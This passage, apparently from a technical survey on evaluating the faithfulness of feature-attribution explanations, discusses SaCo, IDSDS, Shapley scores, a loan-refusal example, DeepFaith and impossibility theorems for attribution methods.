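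In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A recurrent network with an attention layer learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than random scores would give them. When they trained the network ten more times, the average share was only 10.3%.

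They also tried labels that kept some connection to the birds. If each picture keeps its original label with probability $r$, a model can get a fraction $r$ of the pictures right without using the alteration. They show that, for a nearly perfect model, the altered region's Shapley share must then be at least $1.5 - r$. With $r = 0.8$, the region should receive at least 70% of the credit. SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley scores, but as $r$ increased, its attribution fell as expected only for watermarks, not for the other alterations.

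This method works with ordinary architectures and training, so its results are closer to practice than those from hand-built networks. But the networks have learned an unusually simple rule, and an explanation method might do better or worse on a model that combines many weak cues. The experimenter also knows that the influence lies somewhere in the altered region, but not how much each pixel contributes. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, a developer train one that must use a known feature and check whether the heatmaps highlight it.

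### Training the model on missing patches

Hesse and colleagues measure how much each patch influences an ordinary classifier after training it on images with missing patches. Their method, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), has three steps and doesn't prescribe what the model should use.

1. Train the classifier for another 30 rounds on ImageNet, with one random patch set to zero in half of the pictures. The other half stays complete so that the network remains familiar with normal pictures.
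2. For each test picture, replace each of the 16 patches in turn and record the drop in the logit of the correct class.
3. Compute Spearman's rho between these drops and the total attribution scores of the patches, and average it over all test pictures.

The test pictures are altered in the same way as the training pictures, so a blank patch is no longer a strange input. An earlier protocol, ROAR, also retrained the model, but it removed the pixels that each explanation method ranked highest. Each method therefore had its own retrained model, which made comparisons unfair. Hesse and colleagues choose the missing patches at random, so one model can be used for all methods.

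In a test of 23 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and other models, the best method that works with any model scored only 0.25 on ResNet-50. It was a version of Integrated Gradients. BagNet-33, a network designed to be interpretable, scored 0.797 with its built-in explanations. Its design helps explain the high score, because it adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, which makes the effect of removing one region easy to predict. Before the extra training, BagNet-33's accuracy was 64%, compared with 76% for ResNet-50.

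The rankings were stable. Switching the replacement from zero to random noise gave a rank correlation of 0.99, and switching to a blurred replacement gave 0.96. The correlation was 0.93 between 4 and 16 patches and 0.90 between 16 and 64. The deletion rankings in *Back to the Baseline* were unstable, but Hesse and colleagues removed only one patch at a time, tried three replacements instead of 11, and trained a new version of the network for each replacement. Their result suggests that the replacement matters much less under these conditions. It doesn't show that the choice is harmless for a network without the extra training.

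The test evaluates a retrained model rather than the one that needs explaining. Hesse and colleagues checked how much the extra training had changed the networks. ResNet-50's confidence in the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps also stayed similar. These are good signs, but similar confidence on complete images doesn't guarantee that each patch has a similar influence in both models. A network trained on images with missing patches may learn to rely less on any one patch. An auditor who has to explain a particular deployed model can't substitute a retrained one, and the extra training took about seven hours even for ResNet-50.

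Hesse and colleagues also ran the same kind of test without the extra training. The two tests' rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.89, so the simpler test is probably good enough to separate strong methods from weak ones. It is less reliable for choosing the best method. Grad-CAM and its relatives ranked highest without the extra training, but Integrated Gradients ranked highest with it.

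## What an attribution score claims about the model

Even when the measured influences are right, an order violation counts against an explanation only if the explanation implied something that the measurement contradicts. A score is just a number, and it makes no claim until someone reads it in a particular way. The pairwise tests rest on one such reading, and the argument behind them has three steps:

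1. A higher score means that a feature has more influence than any feature with a lower score.
2. Influence is the change in the output when one replaces that feature alone and keeps everything else.
3. An order violation therefore shows that the explanation is unfaithful.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but both are open to dispute.

### Three readings of the same scores

The first premise is that the scores rank input features by influence, although Shanklin and colleagues note that people can also use them to predict changes or select a few features. They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that checking whether a claim is accurate requires knowing what it claims. Requiring an explanation to be faithful therefore doesn't determine which test to use.

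Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has four features and an output of 20. Replacing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations of this output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each score and the measured drop, so it tests how well the scores predict the drops. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest scores. Their paper doesn't cover SaCo, but its values follow from the same four drops.

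| Scores of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | SaCo (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 0.40 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 | −0.60 |

Each of the three explanations scores best on one of the measures. The first matches the measured drops exactly but comes last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because features 1 and 2 do little without the others. On their own, they produce an output of 1, compared with 6 for features 3 and 4.

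The measures disagree even though the model, the input and the replacement are the same throughout. Shanklin and colleagues think this happens because the general idea of faithfulness is incomplete, and each measure completes it in a different way. They conclude that the disagreement is not measurement error, which better experiments could reduce. They also do not think researchers hold rival ideas of faithfulness, because all the measures they analyse judge an explanation by the model's outputs.

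### SaCo as a set of choices

Shanklin and colleagues call the three choices in any test the comparisons $\nu$ (which altered inputs to use), the assessment $\ell$ (how to judge each response) and the aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ (how to combine the judgements). They write every test in the form

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\ell(\omega; s)]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input, $s$ the output that needs explaining and $\omega$ a single comparison. They also set four conditions that keep the components separate:

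1. The experimenter chooses the comparisons without consulting the model again, once the input and the explanation are known.
2. Each assessment uses the model's output only for the original input and for one altered input.
3. The aggregation depends only on the distribution of the assessments. If the assessments are single numbers, raising one of them must never lower the result.
4. The explanation affects the comparisons, the assessment or both.

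Wu and colleagues' version of the SaCo algorithm seems to break the second condition because it checks whether one group has at least as much influence as another, which takes two altered inputs. But one can rewrite it so that each comparison involves a single group. The assessment is then a pair of numbers, the group's influence and its score, and groups are compared only in the aggregation. Shanklin and colleagues treat faithfulness correlation in the same way, which makes it the measure most similar to SaCo.

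| Component | Faithfulness correlation | SaCo |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | random subsets of a fixed size | the $K$ groups from the sorted scores |
| Assessment | drop in output, summed scores | drop in output, summed scores |
| Aggregation | Pearson correlation | Gini correlation |

In this form, SaCo meets all four conditions. The sorted scores determine the groups, so the experimenter can form them without using the model. Each assessment uses one altered input. The Gini correlation depends only on the distribution of the pairs, even with SaCo's generous rule for ties. The explanation affects both the comparisons and the assessment.

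SaCo meets the conditions, but someone still has to justify its choices to show that it is the right test. The two premises correspond to two of these choices. The first is which comparisons to make, and SaCo replaces one group at a time. The second is how to aggregate the results, and SaCo rewards the expected order, weighted by attribution gap.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues think the setting in which people use an explanation can justify some choices over others. Their example is the letter a US lender must send after refusing credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

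They examine a procedure that Vijayan Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related columns into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. A version of the Shapley method then divides the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors. The letter names the factors with the largest shares.

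Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure selects the same reasons as a variant of faithfulness correlation. This variant replaces random sets of factors with the reference applicant's values and correlates the resulting drop in the score with the fraction of the named factors that each set contains. The bank's method for choosing reasons therefore implicitly tests faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the setting supports such a test.

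A letter refusing a loan has to explain why the lender refused it rather than approving it, so the reference should be an applicant who would have got the loan. An example in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The letter should also show applicants where they fell short, which again favours a reference close to the threshold. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, although their own illustration uses a more favourable one, the 75th percentile of each column. Photographs have no comparable standard for what should replace a missing region, so the choice between grey and black is harder to defend.

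The setting gives less guidance about interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization (using a large part of one's credit limit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Effect of replacing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
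| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter giving two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, but correcting the utilization figure alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of those. If that figure were a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. The Shapley shares have a SaCo of −0.71, so they would count as badly unfaithful under a pairwise test.

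The single replacements don't give a better letter in every respect. They would put credit history and utilization at the top, which counts the same 4 points twice. An applicant who fixed both would lower the log-odds by 4, compared with 5.5 for late payments and inquiries. Fixing late payments and one of the two interacting factors would lower them by 7, the most of any pair, but neither list puts such a pair at the top.

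Shanklin and colleagues don't say which approach is best, but they conclude that anyone who uses Shapley shares for these letters has to explain why dividing a joint effect should decide which reasons an applicant sees. They examine only the choice of comparisons and leave the assessment and the aggregation to later work, so even this well-regulated case doesn't yet have a fully justified test.

### Shapley scores and the single replacement

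The loan example also shows what is wrong with the second premise. A Shapley score is an average over subsets of the other features, and with $p$ features each subset $S$ has the weight

$$\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}$$

A single replacement measures only the case in which $S$ contains all $p-1$ other features, and the formula gives that case a weight of $1/p$. For a picture with ten groups, the pairwise test therefore checks only a tenth of the weight in a group's Shapley score. If the features act independently, the test loses nothing, because a feature's contribution is the same whatever $S$ contains. If they interact, a perfectly calculated Shapley score can fail the test. For example, if the model can recognize an elephant from either ear, replacing one ear has little effect, even though both ears have positive Shapley scores.

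So a low SaCo for SHAP can mean that SHAP estimated the Shapley scores badly, or that it estimated them well and they answer a different question. An experimenter can find out which. Ten groups have 1,024 subsets, so 1,024 model runs are enough to calculate the exact Shapley score of every group for a given replacement. If the heatmap agrees with these scores but not with the single replacements, the cause is interaction. If it agrees with neither, the method has failed at its own task. (The sum of the pixels' Shapley scores can differ slightly from the score of the group as a unit, so small differences mean little.)

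### How people read the scores

Defenders of the pairwise test can reply that what a method was designed to calculate doesn't matter if people read its scores as a ranking of influence. Wu and colleagues start from this reading. Sarpong and Commey likewise say that users ask which features mattered, and by how much. Someone who sees a bright region in a heatmap is unlikely to think of it as an average over a thousand partly blank pictures.

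Ruishan Liu and colleagues made this reading in a 2021 study that used Shapley values to examine the eligibility rules for cancer trials. They took values close to zero to mean that a rule "had no effect" on the measure of patient survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this as an example of an inference that Shapley values don't support, because the output can still depend on a feature whose score is zero.

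This reply defends the test convincingly, but it changes what we can conclude from a violation. If a method's scores correctly measure one quantity and readers take them to measure another, a violation shows that the readers' inference is wrong, not that the method has miscalculated. Captioning the scores more clearly may then fix the problem without changing the method.

The objection to the second premise also has a limit. If developers could always answer a bad result by saying that their scores mean something else, no experiment could count against their method, so they have to define the scores in advance. Shapley scores have such a definition, and 1,024 model runs can check whether they meet it. Raw attention weights come with no claim about the output, so anyone who presents them as an explanation has little basis for objecting when a test uses the ordinary reading.

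### Explanations that win by construction

If attribution scores should mean what the test assumes, the best explanation is occlusion on the test's own patches, since its scores are the measured influences. The test is therefore circular as a way of finding the best method, because its assumption already determines which method does best. It also seems redundant, since anyone who has measured the influences of ten groups to check a heatmap could show those influences instead.

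The circularity would be harmless if one explanation were best on every reasonable measure, because the choice of measure would then hardly matter. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim, with a theorem stating that a single explanation is optimal on ten measures of faithfulness. SaCo is not one of the ten. Four of them compare summed scores with changes in the output, and the other six remove or insert features in order.

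But the theorem assumes that there is an explanation whose summed scores, for any collection of feature sets, correlate with the effects of removing those sets at least as well as any other explanation's scores do. This is a strong assumption, and it fails in the example of the elephant's ears, where either ear (A or B) is enough for an output of 0.9 and C adds 0.05.

- Removing B alone changes nothing and removing C alone lowers the output by 0.05, so C needs a higher score than B.
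- Removing A and B together lowers the output by 0.90, but removing A and C together lowers it by only 0.05. A and B therefore need a higher total than A and C, which means that B needs a higher score than C.

No scores can satisfy both. The required explanation exists when effects add up and none of them is negative, because the measured influences then correlate perfectly with the effect of every set. In that case occlusion is best on all ten measures, and the pairwise test picks the right winner. Once features interact, the required explanation may not exist, so the theorem may not apply, and the conflict between measures that Shanklin and colleagues describe returns.

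Guo and colleagues also trained a network, DeepFaith, to produce scores that do well on the ten measures. It had the best or joint-best average rank in all 12 of their tasks, which was likely because they used the same measures to choose its training examples. The results for occlusion are more informative. Occlusion tied for first in both news-classification tasks, where it removed one word at a time, but on ImageNet its average rank was between 8.9 and 10.9 among 15 methods. The large sliding window they used for images may explain part of this difference, but the results still show that scores based on single replacements don't automatically do well on other measures.

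The pairwise test is more useful for methods that run faster than occlusion. Guo and colleagues report how long each method takes to explain one ImageNet prediction by DeiT, a vision transformer.

| Method | Milliseconds per picture |
|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 3.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 6.0 |
| Plain gradient | 11.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 95.1 |
| Occlusion | 115.4 |
| LIME | 121.1 |

Suppose a company wants to explain a million predictions about pictures. Measuring influence directly, by occluding ten groups of pixels in each picture, would take 11 million model runs. Testing a faster method against occlusion on 1,000 of the pictures takes only 11,000 of those runs, and shows how closely the faster method's ranking matches the one from occlusion. Because occlusion serves only as the standard, the test is no more circular than checking a quick medical test against a slow, reliable one.

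This kind of check is particularly useful for explainers like DeepFaith, which, once trained, produces scores without running the model it explains. If the company updates the model but not the explainer, the heatmaps will stay the same while the influences change. Replacing a few groups of input features and running the updated model could reveal the mismatch.

### What an impossibility theorem rules out

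Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a user who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing at certain questions about the model. Because the result is limited to certain questions, it does not show that scores that take little compute can never carry information about a model, which would leave no reason to test them.

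The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, which can be a blank input or the training data. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes by up to $\delta$, for example whether it rises or falls. The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside this small range, as a blank input usually does, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour inside the range combined with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

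The proof relies on the model being unconstrained outside the range. For example, two models might each have a single feature, with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Both output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the current value, but near 1, one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls. Completeness requires a score of 0.5 for both, so someone who sees only the score can't tell whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can construct such a pair for any two local behaviours and any score.

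The formal result concerns a decision rule that looks at the scores and chooses between two possible behaviours. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the scores achieves equality, with 0.5 for both. The result is a worst-case guarantee over all models in the class, so SHAP may still be useful for a particular trained network, but using it requires some further reason to trust the inference.

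Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks for each dataset, then raised and lowered one feature at a time by a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. No method did well on the images, but each feature there was a single pixel, which makes the task much harder than if each feature were a tenth of a picture.

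#### Small changes and full replacement

The theorem has less bearing on pairwise tests than its title suggests. In the two-model example, replacing the feature with 0 lowers both outputs by 0.5, which equals the score. Every model used to prove the impossibility is a sum of functions of single features, so if the baseline is a single input, completeness and linearity force each score to equal the effect of replacing that feature with its baseline value. A pairwise test that used this replacement would find no order violations in any of these models.

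The two results are compatible because the theorem is about changing a feature slightly, while the pairwise test is about replacing it altogether. A high SaCo is therefore no evidence about small changes. For example, a lender's scores could correctly rank the effects of replacing each factor with the reference applicant's value, and the lender could still be wrong to tell an applicant that a slightly higher income would help.

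The theorem limits only what people can infer from attribution scores, so it doesn't apply to direct measurement. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on inputs close to the original, and they prove that this works if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. However, it can take many runs. In their example with ten pixels, detecting whether a 5% change in the pixels could move the output by more than 1% took roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

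The theorem is about what a reader can learn from attribution methods that meet its two requirements. SHAP meets both, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. Sarpong and Commey's summary can therefore mislead, because it describes the theorem as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

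### Agreement as a substitute for measurement

Because direct measurement takes a lot of computation, researchers sometimes compare a new explanation with established ones instead. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights ranked words differently from gradients and leave-one-out scores, and concluded that the weights don't explain the model. Other researchers then presented higher agreement with such scores as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

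Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked how well the established methods agree. They used the methods to explain the predictions of DistilBERT (a small transformer from 2019) and an older recurrent network on 500 random test inputs from each of five text datasets. They trained three copies of each model. The table shows the average Kendall's tau between pairs of methods on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

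| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Grad-SHAP uses Integrated Gradients to estimate SHAP scores, and Deep-SHAP uses DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. So the methods that agree most on each model share much of their calculation, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are meant to estimate the same quantity, but their rankings on DistilBERT are almost unrelated. At least one of them must be a poor estimate there, and we can't tell which from the correlation.

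Neely and colleagues give three reasons to stop using rank correlation between explanations as a test. First, if the established methods don't agree with each other, a new method shouldn't fail the test merely for disagreeing with them. Second, similar explanations can have unrelated rankings. For one film-review sentence, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but their average tau was 0.01. Third, the comparison assumes that there is one ideal ranking, although several rankings may be faithful to different aspects of the model.

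The second of these reasons also applies to a pairwise test that counts every pair equally. One way to address it is to weight pairs by their attribution gap, as SaCo does. The third reason is much the same as the objection by Shanklin and colleagues, and the only way to address it with a test based on influence is to state which question the test is meant to answer.

As an alternative, Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. Human judgment alone would measure how plausible the explanations are rather than how faithful they are to the model.

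Their argument also needs a qualification for Jain and Wallace's original comparison. Leave-one-out removes a single word and records the change in the output, so its scores are measured influences. Comparing attention with gradients tests whether two explanations agree, but comparing it with leave-one-out scores is a pairwise test with Kendall's tau, whose result doesn't depend on any other explanation method being right.
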